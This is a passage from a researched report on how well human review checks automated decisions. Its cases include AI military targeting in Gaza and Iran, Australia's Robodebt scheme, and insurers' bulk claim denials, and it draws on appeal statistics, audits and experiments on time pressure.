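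The two sides are partly describing different things, rules and practice, since officers under pressure may skip an examination that a directive requires. But they also disagree about what the system does, and on that point the military's earlier remarks support the officers. Abraham describes a 2023 lecture in which the commander of an Israeli military AI centre said that his unit ranked people by their similarity to known militants and chose a threshold. The commander added that people make the final decisions. In November 2023 the military also acknowledged using automatic tools to produce targets "at a fast pace", according to a New Yorker article that the AI Incident Database reproduces.

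The 20-second figure is one officer's testimony about the early part of the war, and nobody has published measurements that could confirm it. Abraham's sources also said that the army later stopped the mass bombing of junior militants in their homes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge claims about these systems without access to them. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza used faulty data and inexact approximations.

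### Target review in the Iran war

In its 2026 war with Iran, the United States picked targets even faster. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* credits Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, estimates that Israel averaged about 478 targets a day early in the Gaza war.

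On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using AI and said that humans always make the final decision to strike, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. This is only modestly reassuring, because by Abraham's account B. also made a final decision. It would be more useful to know how long each American reviewer had, what they looked at and how often they said no. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

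The public evidence is indirect. In US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts about 84%, according to Tech Brew. These figures may be out of date, and recognising a truck is only one part of choosing a target. But an error rate of about 40% leaves reviewers many mistakes to correct. By the error formula, they would improve on Maven's accuracy as long as *d* was more than 1.5 times the false-override rate *f*.

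Al-Monitor, citing media reports, writes that the targets on the first day included a school in a building that had once belonged to a military complex. The strike, in Minab, prompted criticism of the Pentagon's push for AI targeting, which *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) covered that month. Software did not necessarily choose the school, because an outdated record could mislead a human planner just as easily. In either case, reading the same record more slowly would not have revealed the mistake, but a recent photograph might have.

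At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In November, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed the early use of military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This does not prove that the AI caused the rise, but it counts against the claim that AI had made strikes safer.

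### Experiments that vary the time

Nobody can ethically randomise how long officers have before a strike. Researchers have instead given online volunteers harmless tasks and changed the clock.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate. Each person judged 36 students, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. For eight of the students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, so the facts tended to contradict the answer shown.

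Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other 28 students, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. The reported accuracy figures imply that the AI was also wrong about seven of those 28, but participants seem to have had no knowledge that would expose these errors. Extra time mainly helped when participants had evidence that the AI was wrong.

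A second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether it helps to spend more of a limited amount of time on the cases where the AI is unsure. This time the participants saw three useful facts that the AI lacked.

| Group | Seconds per student | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Equal time | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
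| More time when the AI was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, and told how confident the AI was | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Shifting time to the cases where the AI was uncertain had almost no benefit by itself. When people also knew why they had more time, they did better on the uncertain cases the AI got wrong, but still far worse than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group. Participants who got extra time without an explanation also rejected more of the AI's confident answers, many of which were right, so Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants came to distrust the AI.

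*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied the time pressure and the order of work. Its 316 participants spent 20 minutes choosing medicines for sick aliens by following written rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Half of the participants saw two countdowns, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien, which they could exceed. In the results below, a second-best medicine counts as half right.

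| Arrangement | Timers | Followed a wrong or second-best recommendation | Average score | Seconds per alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | – | 66% | 86 |
| No AI | Yes | – | 51% | 44 |
| AI-first | No | 41% | 77% | 76 |
| AI-first | Yes | 59% | 74% | 41 |
| AI-second | No | 36% | 79% | 79 |
| AI-second | Yes | 44% | 76% | 55 |

Time pressure made people in the AI-first group much more likely to follow a poor recommendation. The increase in the AI-second group was smaller and less certain. Yet the two groups' scores did not differ significantly, and the AI-second group took 14 seconds longer per alien under time pressure. Time pressure hurt people without AI the most. When time is short, relying on an AI that is usually right can be sensible, even though more of its errors get through.

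The order of work mattered more for some people than for others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants by how often they followed poor recommendations, a habit that stayed fairly stable through the session. In a group that saw a random mixture of AI-first, AI-second and unaided puzzles, the more compliant half scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure with AI-first and 70% with AI-second. The less compliant half showed no clear gain from answering first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an employer could reserve the slower AI-second procedure for difficult cases and for staff who tend to defer.

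An earlier experiment with 159 people found no significant increase in reliance on bad advice when participants were timed. Each participant alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and once they had worked with a timer, they kept hurrying without it. If reviewers at work behave the same way, giving them more time after months of rushing may not change much at first.

These participants were solving puzzles with all the information on one screen, and no lives were at stake. But the pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study were experts, and they also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure.

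### How many reviewers a target list needs

An army that wants its reviewers to take longer can work out what that would cost:

hours of review per day = recommendations per day × minutes per recommendation / 60

Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, cites The Washington Post as reporting that Maven could process 5,000 targets a day once it included large language models, up from fewer than 100. Reviewing 5,000 recommendations a day at ten minutes each would take about 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds each, it would take about 28 hours, which four people could cover. A team of 20 working eight hours each would have just under two minutes per recommendation.

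Careful review is more feasible than these numbers make it look, because an army only has to review the targets it intends to strike, not everything its software can generate. At the later pace of the Iran war, 300 to 500 targets a day, spending ten minutes on each would take 50 to 83 hours of work a day, or roughly six to ten shifts. At the same rate, 50 analysts could have reviewed Lavender's 37,000 names in about 16 working days. Ten minutes may be far too little to establish that somebody is a militant, but the staff time needed does not by itself explain a check of 20 seconds.

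According to Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that targeting 1,000 sites took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in the Iran war. If that person worked 12 hours a day without a day off, they had an average of about ten minutes per target, including any checking.

Extra staff can review a longer list, but they cannot postpone a deadline. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide, and more reviewers would not have given them longer. A few people with different sources of information might have used that minute better, for example by asking headquarters which aircraft were due to land.

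More time also doesn't help a reviewer who can't use it to check further evidence. B. could have used ten minutes to find out who was carrying a phone, if he had access to the raw intelligence and permission to look. Without those, he could only have spent the time listening to the same man's voice. An organisation setting the length of a review should therefore first identify the errors it expects and the evidence that would expose them, then allow enough time to get that evidence. The same applies to an insurer whose doctors review refusals in bulk.

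### When delay costs lives

The best case for acting quickly comes from situations like the one the Patriot crew believed they were in. Let *p* be the chance that the object on the screen is a real missile, *M* the number of people it would kill and *F* the number who die if the crew shoots down a friendly aircraft. If the crew cannot learn any more in time, firing saves lives on average when

*p* · *M* > (1 − *p*) · *F*

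Suppose an incoming object is either a missile that would kill ten people or a friendly aircraft carrying two. Firing saves lives on average whenever the chance that it is a missile is above one in six. A crew that waited until it was sure would lose more lives to missiles than it saved by sparing friendly aircraft. An automated response could also protect people from missiles that arrive before any human can react.

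Supporters of AI targeting argue more broadly that fast decisions matter in war. Cooper said that AI tools help American leaders decide faster than the enemy can react. A speaker at a Palantir event, quoted by Al-Monitor, claimed that cutting the process from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. One of Abraham's sources defended Lavender by saying that in war there is no time to investigate every target.

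This argument is less convincing for target lists than for missile defence. A suspected junior militant at home with his family is not about to attack anyone. The army may lose its chance to strike him if he leaves, but that has to be weighed against the risk of killing the wrong man and everyone else in the house. According to B., much of the hurry came from commanders who kept demanding more targets. The army could have reduced that pressure.

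When there really is little time to decide, people can make much of the judgement earlier, when they set the rules that the machine and its crew will follow. The RAF board's findings show that planners could have narrowed the classification criteria to the missiles Iraq was thought to have, and routed aircraft with the Patriot batteries in mind, before the Tornado took off and without a one-minute deadline. The commander who reviewed the findings recommended an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, both of which could also be decided on in advance.

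The Tornado was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to its base. In an ordinary pre-deployment review, reviewers could have compared those procedures with the computer's criteria and noticed that a friendly aircraft following the procedures might meet the criteria.

But rules made in advance depend on the judgement of the people who make them. People had decided beforehand on both the criteria that the Tornado fitted and the rules of engagement that the crew obeyed. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the Gaza war the army also decided in advance that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians alongside each junior militant. This saved time because nobody had to judge whether each strike was worth the civilian deaths it would cause. Early rules work best for features that hardly vary between cases, such as the flight path of a known missile,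 and work badly when the decision depends on details that change, such as who is in a house on a given night.

### Blame for the person nearest the machine

Keeping a person in a fast process also affects who gets the blame when it fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame for what it did, despite having had little control over it.

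One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tanks. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters, and the designers had built a control room that gave operators incorrect information.

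The RAF board mostly avoided this mistake. It listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the training and the Tornado's faulty IFF. It also noted that the Patriot crew had complied with their rules. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, named the battery's misidentification as the immediate cause but said no single cause was to blame.

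Much like the Patriot crew, an officer with 20 seconds per name has formal power to stop a strike but almost no means of knowing when to use it. But Elish's idea does not excuse everyone who works near an AI system. Another of Abraham's sources said that on a day when strikes had slowed, he added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home. He said he did it entirely on his own initiative, and that in retrospect it seemed like a serious decision.

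## Review after the decision: Robodebt and health insurance denials

Unlike a missile strike, a government debt notice or an insurance denial can be reversed, so organisations may be tempted to skip careful checks beforehand and wait for people to complain. Australia's welfare department did roughly that between 2015 and 2019, and hundreds of thousands of people received demands for money they did not owe. In US health insurance, a doctor is usually supposed to review a denial before it is issued, and the patient can appeal afterwards, so researchers can study both kinds of review.

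### How Robodebt produced false debts

Robodebt was a scheme to recover overpaid benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian banking regulator's summary of the official inquiry, describes how heavily the scheme relied on "income averaging". The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered. Despite the scheme's name, this central rule used simple arithmetic rather than AI.

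This went wrong because the benefit for each fortnight depends on what the person actually earned in that fortnight, as Community Legal Centres Australia explains in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She correctly reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150. The averaging rule gives

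averaged income = (13 × 1,500) / 26 = A$750 a fortnight

apparent overpayment = 13 × 0.5 × (750 − 150) = A$3,900

She owes nothing, but she gets a demand for A$3,900 because the rule counted half of her wages as income from months when she had no job.

Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed government data for the Royal Commission, found that almost nobody with earnings while on benefits had such steady pay, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many people also received benefits for only part of a year. Students were particularly exposed because the academic and tax years do not coincide, according to an Austaxpolicy article about the same research.

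### The checks that the department removed

For years before Robodebt, the department had compared tax records with recipients' reports, but it used a mismatch only as a reason to look at a file. Its officers examined about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer would read the file and contact the recipient, and could legally require an employer to hand over pay records, before deciding whether a debt existed.

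According to a passage from the Royal Commission's report, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the department began treating the tax record as its main source and could act on it without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. It gave the recipient an income figure and a period of work, which might be wrong, and the recipient had to supply details that contradicted them. If the recipient did not, the department automatically raised a debt, potentially with a 10% penalty.

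Under Robodebt, welfare recipients could object before the debt existed, but no official had looked at the case by then. The burden of proof had moved to recipients, who had less access to the evidence than the department did. They often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, which the department had the power to demand itself. One shift worker told a parliamentary committee that officials had instructed them to guess their earnings each fortnight, then sent them a huge debt, and that providing some payslips had made no difference. If people did not respond, the department could send debt collectors and take their tax refunds.

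### How long the correction took

Before Robodebt started, the Department of Social Services warned repeatedly in January and February 2015 that the scheme might need a change in the law, according to LSJ, an Australian legal journal. The proposal that went to cabinet did not disclose that the government would use averaging to determine debts, and the Royal Commission found it misleading. Ministers who might have stopped the scheme before deployment therefore lacked key information.

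By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, but the government kept it going until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts solely on the basis of averaging. Until then, a recipient who successfully disputed a debt cleared only that debt, and the department went on using the same rule to raise others. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* later found that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the whole scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

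Compensation took longer still. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* reports an initial settlement of A$1.8 billion in 2020. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that victims received about A$112 million in 2022, their lawyers appealed in 2024, and the Federal Court approved another A$475 million on 23 June 2026. According to SBS, the earlier settlement did not reflect evidence that the Royal Commission later uncovered.

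About 125,000 registered claimants will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. Katherine Prygodicz, who led their case, had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000, as Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. It also reports that some victims went without food and that some took their own lives, harm that the settlement came too late to prevent.

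### Cigna's denials in bulk

Insurance laws and regulations in many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", which, like Robodebt, applied a simple rule. It checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of illnesses for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. If it was not, the claim went to a doctor for denial.

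Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Former employees said the doctors never opened the patient's file, and one recalled signing 50 denials in ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It declined to answer further questions. The doctor reviewed the refusal to pay before it took effect, but after the patient had already had the test, so the patient could be left with the bill.

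A doctor who does not open the file has almost no way to recognise a wrong denial, so the correct-override rate *d* must have been close to zero. Cigna had designed a process in which its doctors saw no contrary evidence, so "automation bias" is the wrong name for this. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, defended it on cost grounds. Reading every file would have required many more doctors, and in his view everybody benefits when insurers refuse to pay for unnecessary care.

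The cost argument is somewhat persuasive for small bills. Processing an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay. PxDx made it cheap to deny these claims too. But appealing was as much trouble for patients as before, and Cigna expected only 5% of them to do it. As with Robodebt, the organisation saved money on checking and left that work to the people affected.

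One of them, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

Doctors had more time for requests to approve care in advance. According to a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a group of American physicians, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 allotted four minutes to each request, and some doctors complained that they could not do the job properly in that time. At that rate, reviewing the 300,000 bulk denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months.

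### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit over nH Predict, a more sophisticated tool built by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, may establish how much the human reviewers of insurance denials really decide. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with a database of about six million others. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at 91. His insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (Potter, 2026).

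The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a statement to Becker’s from Optum, UnitedHealth's health services arm. Optum said that the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

Both accounts could be partly true if employees made the decisions but had strong reasons to agree with the tool. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news outlet STAT reported from internal documents that managers told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that allows a difference of less than five hours. Potter adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare,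 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that every insurer it had investigated insisted that humans made all final denials. But the subcommittee had documented ways staff may have been under pressure to follow the machine.

The case has not reached trial. A judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith, because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026), issued in March, requires the company to disclose how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company evaluated the staff who made care recommendations. The company does not have to disclose the source code.

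In May 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may slip, because in September the court (2026) extended a deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps. UnitedHealth Group denies the main allegations and argues that the case is unsuitable for a class action (*Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026).

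The lawsuit is also the source of a widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. As Potter explains, the figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that the patients won, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and it would be unknown how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

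### How many denials appeals change

Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. These are private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. For costly services, they usually require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must approve the care before the patient gets it. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research group, insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials they reconsidered. Multiplying the contest rate by the reversal rate gives

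share of all denials changed = 0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093

So appeals changed about 9.3% of denials, or roughly 380,000. About 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) separately examined three kinds of care that patients may need after a hospital stay, using June 2024 data from 19 insurers. These insurers cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026). The table combines the office's findings, as reported in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), with the overall figures. The last column is the product of the two before it.

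| Type of request | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | All denials changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prior authorisation, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Reversal rates for appealed denials range from 36% to 95%, but appeals changed only 9% to 17% of all denials. Citing only the 95% figure would make appeals look like a near-perfect remedy, even though 83% of nursing facility denials stood.

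These figures show how much appeals change outcomes in a system where insurers increasingly use AI, but not how often AI is wrong. Most of these denials are not known to involve AI, and the national data do not record whether an algorithm contributed to a denial, or even what service the patient had requested.

The data on naviHealth are more relevant, but they still do not isolate the role of nH Predict. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that naviHealth denied 14% of requests for admission to a nursing facility, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. On appeal, insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials. These denials were for admission, whereas Lokken's family complains that the insurer cut off care that had already begun.

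### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

People choose which denials to appeal, so appealed denials may differ from the rest. Suppose two hypothetical insurers each issue 1,000 denials, receive 115 appeals, and reverse 93 of the appealed denials, matching the national rates of appeal and reversal.

At the first insurer, 130 of 1,000 denials were wrong, and patients were good at recognising them, appealing 93 of the wrong denials and only 22 of the 870 right ones. At the second, 807 of 1,000 denials were wrong, and patients appealed more or less at random, contesting 93 of the wrong denials and 22 of the 193 right ones. Both insurers report a reversal rate of 81%, although the second made six times as many errors. If every reversal corrected a real error, the national figures would be consistent with any error rate from about 9% to about 98%.

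Even that lower limit is uncertain, because a reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have supplied a document on appeal that was missing from the original request. In that case, a more careful first reading of the original file would not have helped.

Insurers may also reverse denials for tactical reasons. If an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public star rating. KFF suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to reverse those it gets. A reversal rate near 100% could then mean that the insurer hardly contests appeals.

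The error rate for all nursing facility denials is probably lower than the 95% reversal rate on appeal, because patients with strong cases may have been more likely to appeal. Still, an insurer that reverses nearly every denial it reconsiders has good reason to examine the ones that nobody contested.

### Who appeals, and what delay costs

A patient deciding whether to appeal has to weigh more than whether the denial was wrong. In money terms, an appeal is worth making if

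chance of winning × amount at stake > cost of appealing

For van Terheyden's $350 test, even an 80% chance of winning would be worth only $280, and he spent months on the case. As a doctor, he could also tell that the insurer's reasoning was bad. Most patients would know less, and former Cigna employees said the company knew that many would pay rather than appeal.

The pattern of appeals fits this account. Cigna expected 5% of patients to contest PxDx denials, most of which concerned bills of a few hundred dollars. The appeal rate for Medicare Advantage denials was 18% for nursing facilities, where an average stay costs traditional Medicare about $16,000. It was 31% for inpatient rehabilitation (about $24,000 per stay) and 36% for long-term care hospitals (about $43,000). The patients also differed in how ill they were and how much help they had from hospital staff, so money may not fully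 explain the pattern.

If people with the strongest cases appeal first, the reversal rate should fall as appeals become more common. This pattern held across the three kinds of facility but not across insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, both the lowest rates of any large insurer. A low appeal rate can mean that patients have given up or that most of the denials were reasonable.

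The people least able to appeal may face the most denials. HHS OIG found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of requests from everyone else. A frail resident may depend on a relative or staff member even to learn that they can appeal.

For patients leaving hospital, a denial delayed the requested care by five to six days on average, and many had to pay a daily charge while they waited in hospital. An insurer can refund money, but a stroke patient cannot get back a week of early rehabilitation. If the family cannot pay for care while the appeal is pending, the patient may go without it, even if the appeal later succeeds. Repaying money through the Robodebt settlement likewise could not undo the years of distress.

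Appeals therefore work best when the loss is only financial and the person can wait and has the relevant evidence. Van Terheyden met all three conditions, and his appeal still took seven months.

### Audits of a random sample

An audit can examine denials that nobody contested. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials issued by 15 of the largest insurers in the first week of June 2019. Reviewers read the case files and compared each denial with Medicare's coverage rules. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OIG dings Medicare Advantage plans for use of prior authorization*, about 13% of the denied requests met the rules, as did 18% of denied payments in a second sample.

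The insurers' trade group, AHIP, objected that the report gave a misleading impression. AHIP stressed that insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018 and that the auditors had faulted only 33 of 247 denials (ThinkAdvisor, *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials*, 2022). The approval rate shows how often insurers deny care, not how many of their denials were wrong. The second point is a fair reminder that the sample was small. Treated as a simple random sample, it gives an error rate between about 9% and 18%, which is still a far narrower range than the 9% to 98% that appeal figures allow.

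The audit can also be used to estimate roughly how many wrong denials the appeals process missed. In 2019 patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of the time, so appeals reversed a little over 6% of all denials. If 13% of denials were wrong, appeals corrected at most about half of the errors. Given the audit's margin of error, that upper limit could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The real share could be lower because some reversals will have depended on new documents.

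The main weakness of this audit was its timing. HHS OIG published it in April 2022, nearly three years after the denials, and a later review of June 2024 data took two years. Both came out after most patients had recovered, paid for the care themselves or died.

An audit can still lead to changes that protect later patients. Since the 2024 plan year, a federal rule has barred Medicare Advantage plans from applying stricter coverage criteria than traditional Medicare. There is little sign so far that the rule has reduced denials of nursing care. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.6% of requests for nursing facilities in 2022, according to the Senate subcommittee, and 12.9% in June 2024, according to HHS OIG. HHS OIG has also recommended that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data on individual requests, which would make future audits quicker. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage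 Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* still lists that recommendation as unimplemented.

Insurers could audit themselves much faster. Every month, a company could have outside doctors review a random 250 of the previous month's uncontested denials. At half an hour each, this would take 125 hours, only slightly longer than Cigna's doctors spent on 300,000 bulk denials. The company could then reopen any wrongful denials while some patients still needed the care. Australia's welfare department could similarly have compared a few hundred of its first Robodebt notices with employers' fortnightly pay records, which would probably have exposed the averaging error before the national rollout in 2016.

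Sampling is less useful for finding rare errors. If one denial in 1,000 were catastrophically wrong, a sample of 250 would include none of these errors about 78% of the time. An appeal might catch one, because the patient knows something has gone badly wrong. Because appeals and audits find different errors, even an insurer with a low error rate may need both.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

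Some legislators have tried to strengthen the check before a denial instead. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to assess requests for care, but the tool must take account of the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary.

No study seems to have measured whether SB 1120 has made denials rarer or more accurate. Older state laws give some reason to doubt that it has. When Cigna's doctors were signing denials in 1.2 seconds, California already required insurers to conduct a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of claims, and many states required a doctor's review. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that a doctor who merely approved the software's output would have difficulty complying with the state's law. Members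 of Cigna's plans have sued the company in California over PxDx, and according to Potter the case was still pending in September 2026.

State laws may also have limited power over Medicare Advantage, which is a federal programme. The judge in the nH Predict case dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrode them.

If a rule requires a clinician to decide, an insurer can easily satisfy it with just a signature. A regulator could check whether clinicians examine the cases by asking for workload records, which insurers may already keep. Cigna, for example, sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

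## Experiments: reviewing every decision or only those appealed

Insurers' records cannot show whether it is better to review every decision or only the ones people appeal, because the people who appeal are not typical. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to each kind of review. So far, though, the main experiments cover only parts of the question. Some measured how accurate the decisions were, some how fair they were, and some how willing people were to let an algorithm take part.

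### Adjusting an algorithm's prediction

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, most of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict American teenagers' percentiles in a national maths test, where 70 meant doing better than 70% of the others. Participants saw nine facts about each teenager, such as family background and favourite subject, and worked through 20 profiles in blocks of five.

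Before each block, participants chose whether to get predictions from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and picked predictions so that the two sources never differed by more than two percentiles. For 108 participants, the prediction they received became their answer. The other 184 could review the prediction before it took effect and change it as much as they liked.

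Participants who could not change anything chose the model 66% of the time, and those who could make changes chose it seven percentage points more often. The chance to step in made people somewhat more willing to use an algorithm, at least when the alternative was a stranger's guess. Participants also knew that the researchers would give them the source they had not chosen 40% of the time, so their choice was not fully binding.

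The changes made the predictions slightly worse. Participants changed 63% of them and were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 in the group that could not change anything. They were still more confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 in the other group.

Participants stepped in least often on the largest errors, where review should be most useful. They changed 60% of predictions that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they moved them less. They had little chance of doing better, since they saw the same nine facts as the model and never learned any results, so this is not clear evidence of automation bias. A teenager who did far better than her profile suggested looked the same on screen as one who did as expected. A clearer sign of bias is that participants who changed a prediction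 moved it about 0.9 percentiles less when it came from the model than when it came from the other person, although the two predictions were almost identical.

Sele and Chugunova describe a trade-off between uptake and accuracy, and their figures allow a rough estimate of its terms. Let *H* be the average error of whatever people use when they turn the model down. Letting people adjust the model's predictions improves accuracy overall if

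0.73 × 18.0 + 0.27 × *H* < 0.66 × 17.4 + 0.34 × *H*

This holds only when *H* is above about 24 percentiles. If the teenagers' ranks were evenly spread, guessing the 50th percentile every time would be off by about 25 percentiles on average. So on these numbers, the extra uptake is worth the loss of accuracy only if the alternative to the model is nearly useless.

An organisation might do better by limiting how much reviewers can change. In an earlier study, from which Sele and Chugunova took their task, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people used an algorithm more when they could correct it, even if only slightly. A limit keeps bad changes small, but it also stops a reviewer from fully correcting a serious error they know about.

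### When applicants want a person involved

The person who receives a decision and the person who makes it may want different things. Xia, of the business school INSEAD, and three colleagues asked online volunteers to imagine applying for a bank loan. The volunteers compared two banks, one where a person reviews each decision before the applicant hears it and one where a person steps in only if the applicant appeals.

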